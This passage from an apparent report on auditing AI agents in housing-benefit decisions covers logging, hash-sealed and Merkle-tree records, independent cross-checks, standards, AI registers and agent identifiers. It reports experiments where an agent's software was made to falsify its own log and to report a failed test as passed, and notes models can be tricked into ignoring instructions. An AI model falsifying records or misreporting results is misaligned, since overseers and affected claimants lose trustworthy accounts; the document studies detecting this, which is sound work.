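Solozobov observes that many logging systems save enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge it. A perfect rerun would produce 2,400 again, but to judge the refusal, the auditor also has to know whether the right evidence was available, whether the model was fit for the task, and whether the official had grounds to override it.

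### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency can save that text. In the housing case it might read: "The payslip shows pay of 2,400. The limit is 1,800. The claimant does not qualify." An auditor could compare this with entry 5 and quickly notice that the back pay is missing, so the text is worth keeping as a lead.

The reason a model gives doesn't prove what produced the refusal, because it may not be the reason the model used, as the first section explained. Nicholas Caputo warns in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a system might even cite evidence that is not in the file.

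He recommends that explanations cite specific evidence, that agencies check those citations against the record, and that they test the claimed reasons on similar cases. The housing agency could remove the back pay from a copy of the payslip and run the agent on it repeatedly. If the agent still refused, income could not have been the whole reason. The agency could also change only the claimant's address. If the outcomes shifted, the written reason was incomplete. Such tests show how a model tends to behave, which is weaker than knowing what it did in one case.

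Checking citations catches only some problems. Niu cites a 2024 study in which leading commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before they answer, still produced false or unsupported content at rates of roughly 17 to 33 per cent. Caputo says such rates have been falling steadily and thinks people underestimate how often human officials make incorrect statements. Both points are reasonable, but an explanation can be entirely true and still omit what mattered. "Income of 2,400 exceeds 1,800" could do this even though its arithmetic is correct and it cites a real payslip.

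### Records of the system as a whole

An error may have been caused months before the case, for example if the agency tested its agent only on payslips without back pay. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for records at four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the housing agent, these would include why the agency bought it and what the supplier promised in the contract, how the agent performed in testing, what happened in each case, and what earlier audits found.

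They call a system with such records "reviewable", an idea they take from English administrative law. Courts there mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. They ask, for instance, whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often answer that question from the data used in the decision, without an explanation of the model's internal workings.

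Under this framework, records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. Cobbe and colleagues oppose recording everything, partly because too much material can overwhelm a reviewer. They offer a way to decide what to keep, but leave the specific fields to each organisation. The framework's model-building stage is hard to apply to an agent built on another company's model, because the agency may never see the training data. They suggest contracts that require suppliers to provide information and submit to audits.

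In a more ambitious proposal for the United States, Caputo wants agencies to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record whenever they rely on AI in making rules or individual decisions. The dossier would cover the system's role, data, performance, stress tests, monitoring, changes, suppliers and responsible officials. The agency would have to revise it and give notice after any update that significantly changed outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. If the agency also obtained independent verification of its audits, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable.

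Only one of the dossier's nine elements deals with what an auditor can reconstruct about an individual decision, and it would only require the agency to document which explanations and traces are available and their known limits. This is deliberate, because Caputo means the dossier to supplement the ordinary record. But his proposed presumption makes the single-case log more important. A claimant could overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw in the system, and entries 5 and 6 are the kind of evidence that would do so. Without those entries, the claimant would face a court inclined to trust the agency's excellent dossier.

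He argues more broadly that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. For more than a century, he says, agencies have needed more expertise to deal with more complicated problems, and that expertise has made them harder for outsiders to follow. Courts responded by demanding records and procedures, but these eventually became hard to follow too. AI could reverse this if people could ask questions about a huge file in plain language and one audit could cover many decisions. A correction to a shared system would also apply to every later case, whereas a successful appeal against one official may not change even that official's habits.

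Caputo says his argument holds only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, he says, the dossier will just be more paperwork.

As a rough test, suppose the housing agency's staff check 400 cases by hand, at half an hour each, whenever the agent changes materially. Each round of checks takes 200 hours. If the agent changes every month, that comes to 2,400 hours a year, or the work of about one and a half officials. The total would stay much the same if the agency's decisions doubled to two million, which supports the argument as far as volume is concerned.

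The log above has 11 entries, and an official could read it in a few minutes. A more complex case, in which an agent consulted 40 databases and delegated work to five other agents, might produce thousands of entries and take a day to reconstruct. Other AI systems might do most of that reading, as Caputo expects, but then somebody has to check those systems. He presents no measurements of audit costs, so his condition remains untested.

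### What the law requires agencies to log

Official rules are much less specific than the list at the start of this section. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". It says this "may include" logs of the system's version and of changes to it, including who made each change, under what authority and why. It lists capturing inputs and outputs as something an agency may enable or disable. The examples don't include an AI agent's searches and tool calls or an official's actions in a single case, so an agency could follow them closely and still have no entry 5.

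The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It does not specify whether a benefits agent's log must include the output of each tool.

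Article 19 requires providers, the companies or bodies that develop a system, to retain the logs that are under their control. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, such as the housing agency. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. These duties were to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

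The Act can also exempt a system that only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people. An agency might argue that an agent that only assembles files qualifies. If the argument succeeded, the logging duties would not apply to the stage where the housing error arose.

Six months may be too short in any case. If the agency refused the claim in April and a tribunal heard the appeal in December, the agency could already have deleted the log without breaching the Act's minimum. It would make more sense to keep the log until the claimant's last chance to appeal has passed and any appeal under way has ended.

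### Privacy and cost

Processing time and storage are weak reasons to keep a poor log, at least in a case as simple as this one. The housing agent makes three tool calls per decision, including its search. Intercepting them at 8.3 milliseconds each would add about seven hours of processing across a million decisions. If each record took up five megabytes, including scans, a year's records would total five terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Security, backups and staff to answer requests would cost more.

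Privacy is a stronger objection. A payslip may reveal a person's employer, bank account and union membership, and a search may turn up medical letters unrelated to the claim. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records collected for review could also attract police or surveillance agencies. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with this principle. They mention redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible answers, but have not established which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

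The agency can store less without losing much that the auditor needs. The log can point to a single stored copy of the payslip instead of repeating it in several entries. For excluded documents, Niu would keep descriptive details and a reason code, so entry 4 needs only the document's type, its date and why the agent dropped it. The agency can also restrict who may open a full record and log each time someone opens one.

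Recording less from the outset is riskier. Solozobov describes three levels of logging. A lightweight record has only the required fields, a sampled record adds abbreviated context and logic, and a full record has everything. If an agency kept full records for refusals and lightweight ones for approvals, because refused claimants are the ones who appeal, it could not reconstruct most of its wrong approvals. It also cannot predict which refusals people will challenge, or add missing details afterwards.

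The housing agency would do better to record every case in full at first. Once the time for appeals had passed, it could delete the detailed records of most cases and keep a random sample for auditors, with names and account numbers removed. It would still hold some claimants' payslips for longer than their own cases required, and it should tell people so when they apply.

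## How can an outsider trust that the log is complete and unaltered?

The agency that refused the claimant also keeps the log of the refusal, or pays a vendor to keep it. If the claimant appeals, the agency supplies the copy that the tribunal sees. Entry 10 of the housing log, which shows that the official opened no source documents, would embarrass the agency, and a vendor that hopes to renew its contract has a similar motive to hide it. Someone with database access could change "none" to "March payslip" in seconds. Most agencies probably won't falsify anything, but an outsider who has only the agency's copy can't tell whether it has been altered.

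In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three keep logs that allow additions but no deletions, but the agent's own software writes them.

### Sealing a log with hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the agency had given an auditor the hash of entry 10 on the day of the refusal, the auditor could hash the entry again later and detect the change to "March payslip".

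A hash chain extends this to the whole log. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so a change to entry 5 also changes the hashes of entries 6 to 11. An auditor who holds only the last hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log. But if the agency alters entry 5 and recalculates every later hash, the new chain is as consistent as the original. The chain protects against tampering by the agency only if somebody outside it already holds one of the original hashes, known as a checkpoint.

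A chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check one decision among a million, because the auditor has to work through every later entry to reach the checkpoint. A Merkle tree avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. For four decision records, it works as follows:

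1. The agency hashes each record.
2. It hashes the first two hashes together, and does the same with the last two.
3. It hashes those two results together. The final hash is the root, which the agency publishes.

Suppose the claimant's refusal is the third record. To prove it is in the tree, the agency supplies the fourth record's hash and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the claimant's record, combines that hash with the fourth record's, combines the result with the hash of the first pair, and compares the final hash with the published root. If they match, the tree contains the record exactly as the auditor sees it. This is called an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't need to see anyone else's file to check it.

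Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, 20 doublings give 1,048,576, so a proof for one of the agency's 1,000,000 yearly decisions needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An auditor can use a consistency proof to check that the agency has only added records to the tree. Suppose the agency publishes a root on Monday for four records and another on Friday for seven. The proof is a single hash that covers records five to seven. If the auditor combines it with Monday's root and gets Friday's, the first four records have not changed. Other tree sizes may need more hashes, but a tree of a million records never needs more than 21.

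The agency could print a root in the official gazette every day and enclose a signed receipt with each decision notice. Website certificates already work much like this. A log issues a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and if the log later cannot prove that it includes the certificate, the holder has evidence against it. A claimant could use a receipt in the same way. The gazette matters because a dishonest log operator can show different people different trees, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge and leave to other mechanisms. This is harder to do when the claimant, the auditor and the tribunal can all look up the root in one place.

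The agency can delete a record, such as a payslip, from the sealed log and keep only its hash, and outsiders can still verify the tree. However, someone could guess a short deleted entry by hashing "income 1,800", "income 1,801" and so on until one matched. To prevent this, the agency can add a random value to each record before hashing and delete that value along with the record.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

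*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agency can use related tools to show that it applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule is secret. A tax authority, for instance, can't publish how it selects returns for audit without helping people who cheat.

The method starts with commitments, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. The agency computes a commitment from a file and publishes it. Nobody can work out the file from the commitment, but the agency can later use a key to reveal the original file, and it can't substitute a different one. The agency commits to its decision rule before deciding any cases, and then to the inputs and outcome of each case.

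A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, without revealing the underlying information. Anyone can check the proof, and also that every case used the same committed rule. If a claimant sues, a court can order the agency to reveal what it committed to.

The method requires software that an auditor can replay exactly. If a program makes random choices, Kroll and colleagues have it calculate them from a recorded number called a seed. The agency must not control the seed, or it could try many and keep the one whose results it preferred. They suggest combining values from several sources, including one that the applicant supplies. Their main example is the lottery that awards 50,000 US visas a year, which some applicants suspect of favouritism.

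Commitments carry over easily to language models. The housing agency could commit to its prompt, the benefit rules, the payslip, the search results and the agent's output. The vendor would usually have to commit to the model itself. But that commitment wouldn't show that the vendor used the same model in the claimant's case. A rerun can't show this either, because the same model may produce different text each time.

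A zero-knowledge proof would show which model ran, but producing one may require too much computation to be practical. Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. An undated summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the computation required is prohibitive for training a model. Training takes far more computation than one benefit decision, so the summary doesn't establish whether proofs of single decisions are practical.

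Even if a proof were easy to produce, it would mean less for an agent than for a fixed rule. An agency can prove that it held everyone to the same income limit, but if it proves only that it ran the same model on everyone, the agent may still have read similar payslips differently. Such proofs are better suited to the ordinary code around the model, such as the eligibility check in entry 7, though a proof there would cover only the comparison with the limit, not the income figure.

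### Errors and gaps that a seal preserves

All these tools protect an entry only after the agency seals it. Entry 6, "regular monthly income 2,400", was wrong when the agent wrote it, so a perfect hash chain would preserve the mistake.

Dai and colleagues had one coding agent's software keep a hash chain over its own log, then made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

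They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the software rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but it saves neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. A benefits agent built this way might request the February payslip and the payroll history together, have both requests rejected, and then request only the March payslip. The log would show only the March request, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had never looked for anything else.

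Careful reading won't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One of the better models flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

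Mathematical proofs about the agent's design have a similar limit. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proves that a certain kind of agent system writes exactly one permanent entry whenever its controlling component rules on a proposed change. The proof doesn't cover whether the system faithfully records information from outside, so a misread payslip could enter the log as an ordinary fact. Sterling also notes that the system will enforce a badly specified rule like any other.

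### Records from independent writers

An auditor needs a record that somebody else wrote to find out what a log omits. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao first turns this into a testable claim that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had beforehand approved a permission covering the recipient and the attachment.

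The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people approve, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user gave in the chat window. The gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no record of a permission covering it. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim. Someone who read only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation as approval.

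In another part of the example, the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao draws no conclusion about this email until another record shows who sent it. The signature couldn't have revealed the discrepancy because it covers only the entries the firm supplied.

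Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to confirm such a claim. Suppose two versions of March are identical except that in the second, the agent sent an extra email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both, so an auditor who relies on it must reach the same verdict in both. If that verdict is "every email had approval", it is wrong in the second. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signed entries are also identical. However, one well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim. The argument is sound, but Zhao constructed the records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real ones.

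For the housing refusal, the document storage system could log which account opened which file, and an auditor could compare that log with entry 10. The model's vendor may hold a copy of the text the agent received from the document reader, with the back pay on its own line. The claimant has the payslips and the notice.

Some of these records are more independent than others. Zhao treats a gateway as independent if a different team in the same firm runs it. That seems too weak a test for a public body defending its own refusal, since both teams answer to the same management. A record held by the claimant or another public body is better evidence.

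Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps detect alterations to an agent's log. They placed a separate logger between the agent's software and the model, and also recorded every program the software started and every file it changed. They then compared these records with the agent's log, looking for entries that appeared in only one. In the cleanest test, where they fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

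They also tried a deception that was harder to detect, in which the software reported to the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same false result in its log. The record of messages to the model then contained the false result too, but the record of programs exposed it in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. This suggests that a benefits agency should log both what the document store returned and what the agent reported to the model.

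The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for benefit claims. A second ledger also won't correct entry 6. If both ledgers show that the agent wrote "regular monthly income 2,400", that establishes only that the agent wrote it.

### Technical standards are still drafts

The main standards for AI logs are unfinished. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final-draft stage by September 2026, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European text builds on the international one and connects it to the AI Act. Once the standards are finished, a provider that follows the European one will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

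VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft covers logs of routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions, including details such as errors, retries and timestamps, but doesn't prescribe a fixed format. It calls for secure storage and rules about who may read, write or delete logs. VDE's summary doesn't mention a second party that also writes log entries, so an agency could perhaps follow all of these rules and still be the only one recording its decisions.

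The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has several relevant drafts. Anyone can submit one, so an individual draft carries no IETF endorsement. The most useful for public agencies is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). In its design, the user, the agent and any outside service each write their own records, which are linked by a shared identifier. According to the draft, an agent's records of its own actions can't give a third party proof that the agent's operator couldn't later deny.

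*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another individual draft, proposes recording each decision to allow or block an agent's action. If the housing agent requested payroll data and the access system refused, this record would show the refusal, which a log of completed actions would miss. B also points out that two matching records don't prove which event came first. The agency's clocks put the official's approval 25 seconds before the notice, but the agency controls the clocks. B proposes that the approval create an unpredictable single-use code that the next system needs before it can act. If the housing agency's system couldn't send a notice without the code, the notice could not have gone out before the approval.

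None of this looks close to formal adoption. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an IETF session to form a working group on common audit records for agents, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft on audit packages for regulators, expired on 24 November. One IETF working group does have a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient.

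### Access to the log, and what to do when it is missing

Vendors often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. That may be a fair reason not to publish a model or a carefully developed prompt, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold entry 5, which contains only what a document reader found on the claimant's own payslip. An agency can avoid most of the dispute by specifying in the purchase contract who owns the logs and how quickly the vendor must produce them.

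Commitments allow secrecy where it is justified, because a judge can inspect the material privately and confirm that it matches what the agency committed to earlier. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes this for secret surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they had behaved consistently. If this can work for surveillance orders, sensitivity should not prevent its use for housing benefit decisions.

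Freedom of information laws give the public more limited access. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records, but it exempts confidential commercial information and files whose release would clearly invade somebody's privacy. A journalist might obtain the agency's logging policy or error statistics, but probably not a claimant's log. Records on a vendor's computers are harder to obtain. When a contractor serves the public on an agency's behalf, Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires the agency to ensure by contract that it can get certain documents from the contractor. That duty may not cover a company that only supplies the agency with a model.

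Public auditors can usually see more, though their powers differ. The UK's National Audit Act 1983 gives the state auditor access to documents that the examined body holds or controls, so the housing agency's contract could determine whether the auditor sees a vendor's log. Australia's Auditor-General Act 1997 lets the auditor direct a person, which can include the vendor, to produce documents.

None of these powers can recover a log that no longer exists. In US federal civil cases, if a party loses electronic evidence with the intent to deprive its opponent of it, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Kroll and colleagues compare this to an agency that can't or won't open its own commitment, and say that an overseer might assume the worst about the contents. But a claimant can rarely prove intent, especially if the agency deleted the log on a routine schedule.

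Zhao is more cautious. If the log that should contain an approval is lost, the auditor should report that it's impossible to tell whether approval was given, because the loss of the log doesn't prove that it wasn't. The auditor should criticise the record-keeping separately. That is accurate as an audit finding, but in an appeal it could leave the refusal in place. It also rewards an agency for losing a log that would count against it.

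In an appeal, it would be fairer for the tribunal to identify what the missing entry could have settled and decide that point against the agency, which controlled the log. If entry 10 were missing, the tribunal would assume that the official had not opened the payslip. It should still examine the payslip, because somebody who regularly earns 2,400 a month isn't entitled to the benefit just because a log entry is missing.

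When auditors review a sample of cases, they should also include those with missing logs in their results. Suppose an auditor draws 400 refusals at random, finds 20 wrong, and can't reconstruct another 40 because their logs are missing. The share of wrong refusals in the sample is then between 5 and 15 per cent. If the auditor dropped the 40 cases and reported 5.6 per cent (20 of 360), the agency would benefit from its own poor records.

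## What do public registers and agent registries tell an auditor?

An auditor needs to know that a system exists before asking for its logs. Governments publish registers of their AI systems partly to give outsiders this information. But a register entry describes the whole system, so it doesn't identify the specific run and agent version that produced the housing claimant's refusal. An agent registry could identify that run, though most work on such registries is still at the proposal stage.

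### What public registers contain

US federal agencies report their uses of AI each year to the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labelled 445 of these high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445.

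These totals don't show how many systems affect real cases. Most of the listed uses were pilots or had not yet entered service, and agencies had retired about 9 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to file. Other agencies can leave out national security uses and most basic research.

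It is also hard to tell how fast government use is growing. GovExec reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop reports nearly 70 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two outlets probably used different versions of that year's inventory. Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman said its actual use of AI had not changed much. The agency had started to list research projects it previously left out.

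Other registers have different filing rules and ask for different information.

| Register | Who files | What an entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, with the exemptions above | Purpose, expected benefits, stage of development, supplier, whether high-impact |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies at all levels; no legal duty to file when it opened in December 2022 | Purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement, risks |
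| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some of their agencies, under a 2024 policy | Owner, role in the decision, human oversight, data, model details, risks |
| Canadian federal register | Federal institutions | Purpose, users, supplier, stage; a separate directive requires published impact assessments for systems that make or support decisions |
| Planned EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them | Purpose, inputs and basic logic from the provider; a summary of the impact on rights from the authority |

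The size of a register depends as much on its filing rules as on how much AI a government uses. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in the British register in January 2025. Canada's register listed more than 400 systems when it opened that November. The British standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, so the British register would have fewer entries even if every department filed on time.

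The EU database may eventually be the most useful of these for benefit decisions. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set it up. Under Article 49, the provider must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and a public authority must register its own use of the system. The housing agency would therefore have an entry under its own name, linked to the supplier's. These registration duties, like the Act's logging duties, won't apply to benefit systems until December 2027. Entries for law enforcement, migration and asylum will go into a section that the public can't see.

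As adopted in 2024, the Act also required providers to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider of an agent that assembles files might claim this exemption. An auditor could at least find the system in the register and read why the provider considered it exempt.

### What the IRS left out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had access to two lists of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. One was internal and the other public. The internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of them were outside public reporting, because the IRS considered them too sensitive or because they were exempt research projects. Six months earlier, the public list had contained 49 uses, fewer than half of the 107 on the internal list.

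Some of this secrecy is reasonable for a tax authority. But the IRS could publish how many uses it withholds and their general purposes without describing how they work.

The internal list was also incomplete. It omitted AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials said they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. It also omitted several contracted tools that helped criminal investigators gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries told GAO they knew about the agency's AI rules but didn't know the rules applied to contractors' tools. By May 2025 the procurement office had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, although GAO considered a keyword search feasible.

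Other systems were listed late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify staff and other users who might misuse its data, but did not list it until June 2025. A benefits agency could also be late to list an agent, especially if a supplier added it to software the agency already used. A system may therefore be in use even if it isn't in a register, and an auditor is more likely to find it through contracts, invoices and interviews with staff.

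GAO found that 62 entries had at least one fault. Over a quarter of all the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. One fault that could seriously mislead an auditor was a single IRS entry that covered three uses of the same tool. The IRS had built the tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose people and firms for enforcement audits. The IRS saw no problem because the goals were similar, but GAO wanted separate entries, since each unit affected different taxpayers and might create different risks. Separate entries are better for auditing because a tool that works well for one group may work badly for another.

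Staff cuts made these problems worse. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because the team had lost people, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials preferred a partial entry to none. That is sensible in an internal list, because staff can phone the contact, but a partial entry would be much less useful to a member of the public. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it published a clearer policy on contracted and sensitive tools.

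### Whether registers are worth the paperwork

Registers have helped researchers do work that would otherwise have been difficult. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution used the US inventory to show that large agencies were expanding their use of AI faster than small and medium ones. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, compared entries from two years. She told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had previously described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that its 2025 entries had less detail. The department might still be applying the same protections.

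Agencies can benefit as well. Two IRS units built separate tools to find possible audit issues in the same tax form. Officials from one unit told GAO that they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other unit's tool sooner.

Registers might also deter misuse, since an official who has to publish a system's purpose and legal basis has a good reason to make sure it has both. This seems plausible but is hard to test, because nobody keeps a list of the systems that agencies decided not to build. The US evidence covers what agencies disclosed, so it cannot show whether disclosure changed their plans.

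There is better evidence for the view that registers become paperwork. NASA's reported total of AI uses rose more than twentyfold, though its actual use changed little. US agencies are supposed to give each use a permanent ID so that people can follow it from year to year even if its name changes, but some don't maintain these IDs. Agencies also judge for themselves whether a use is high-impact, and they decided that 110 uses presumed high-impact under the rules were not. An agency could file every form on time and still publish very little that would help someone whose claim was wrongly refused.

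Registers still seem worth having, mainly as a way to find systems to audit. Adding a few fields would help far more than writing longer descriptions. An auditor would want to know how many decisions each system handles in a year, how many go against the applicant, and when the agency last changed the model or its instructions. The auditor could then start with the systems that refuse the most people or have changed most recently.

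### Why a register entry can't identify one agent

Suppose the housing agency publishes an excellent entry. It describes an assistant that reads claims and drafts decisions for officials, and it names the supplier, the model and a contact. The same entry would cover every copy of the assistant, even if the agency runs thirty at once, changes the prompt in April and gives one copy access to a payroll database as a trial.

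Version numbers narrow down which agent handled a claim but don't identify it. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), every agent in a given setting must have a unique identifier. A version tag doesn't meet this condition because all agents from one release share it, and neither does a hash of the model's weights. The paper calls such attributes partial identifiers. Entry 2 of the housing log contains only partial identifiers, model version 7.1 and prompt version 12, so an auditor can tell what kind of agent handled the claim but not which one.

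Aviation solves a similar problem by giving each aircraft a tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance history and information about its model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparable IDs for instances of AI systems. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. For the housing agency, it would be one run of the agent on one claim.

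Designers of internet standards are still working out when each level of detail matters. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity specialist, attended a recent meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, where two working groups discussed the question. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), she writes that the field has often been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, and that a service may need one, or neither, depending on its purpose. An auditor reconstructing a refusal needs to identify the instance, whereas an official switching off a faulty release needs to identify the software.

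### How an agent registry would work

A registry record for the agent in the housing case might look like this, assuming the document reader is itself a small agent.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HB-7.1-12:0048213 |
| Owner | Head of Housing Claims |
| Version | Model 7.1, prompt 12, benefit rules of 1 January |
| Permissions | Search the agency's files, read payslips, check eligibility, draft decisions |
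| Not permitted | Read medical files, send notices |
| Passed work to | Document reader DR-3:0091177, for the March payslip only |
| Valid | 2 April, 09:14 to 09:44 |
| Status | Expired |

Chan and colleagues suggest a simple format for the identifier, which the example follows. The part before the colon identifies the system and changes when the model changes, and the part after it identifies the instance. Chan and colleagues would also give a regenerated answer its own identifier, with a link to the original. If an official didn't like the agent's first draft and asked for another, the auditor could see that the refusal was a second attempt.

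The housing agency would probably have to issue these identifiers itself. Chan and colleagues mainly have in mind the companies that run AI systems for users, but they point out that such a company can't always detect a new instance. If a user combined several rented models into one system, the company would see only separate requests and wouldn't know they all belonged to one housing claim.

**Binding it to an owner and permissions.** South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt two widely used login standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. People already use OAuth when they let a calendar service read their bookings on an airline's website. The proposal uses three tokens, which are small signed files that software presents when it asks for access:

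1. A user token identifies the person who gives the agent its task.
2. An agent token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits.
3. A delegation token authorises the agent to act for the person. The person signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can quietly attach it to another agent.

The delegation token also sets the limits of the task and gives the permission's expiry time or a way to check whether somebody has revoked it. It can include an address for audit records. In the housing agency, the head of housing claims might sign one token for each kind of task. The signature would show who set the agent to work, but the legal authority has to come from statute.

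South and colleagues warn against setting an agent's permissions with a prompt alone. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and somebody may trick the model into ignoring its instructions. They prefer rules that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of the databases that an agent may read. A language model could translate an official's plain-English instructions into such rules, and the official would check them before they took effect. If the agency kept every version of the rules, an auditor could look up the permissions that applied on 2 April.

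These permissions control access better than they control judgment. Software can easily stop an agent from opening medical files, but a rule like "count only regular pay as income" is much harder to write as a permission. Applying that rule requires interpreting the payslip, which the housing agent got wrong.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, it should pass on no more authority than it has. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that prevent a sub-agent from widening the permissions it receives. In the example, the main agent may read any payslip, but the document reader may open only the March one. If the document reader passed work to a third agent, that agent couldn't open February's payslip either.

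Chan and colleagues propose linking the identifiers of parent and child agents. They imagine somebody who uses one agent to create many others, each of which makes scam phone calls. An investigator who starts with a single call could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. This depends on companies cooperating, because the scammer could use one that doesn't issue identifiers.

Delegation records show who had permission to act, but Nian and colleagues observe that tracing which agent in a long chain caused a result is still largely an open problem. In the housing case, the registry shows that the main agent and the document reader both had permission to handle the payslip. The auditor still needs entries 5 and 6 of the log to see which of them made the mistake.

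Every system the agent uses should add the agent's identifier to its log entries. The auditor could then search the logs of the agent, the document store and the notice system for that identifier, such as HB-7.1-12:0048213, and put the results in order.

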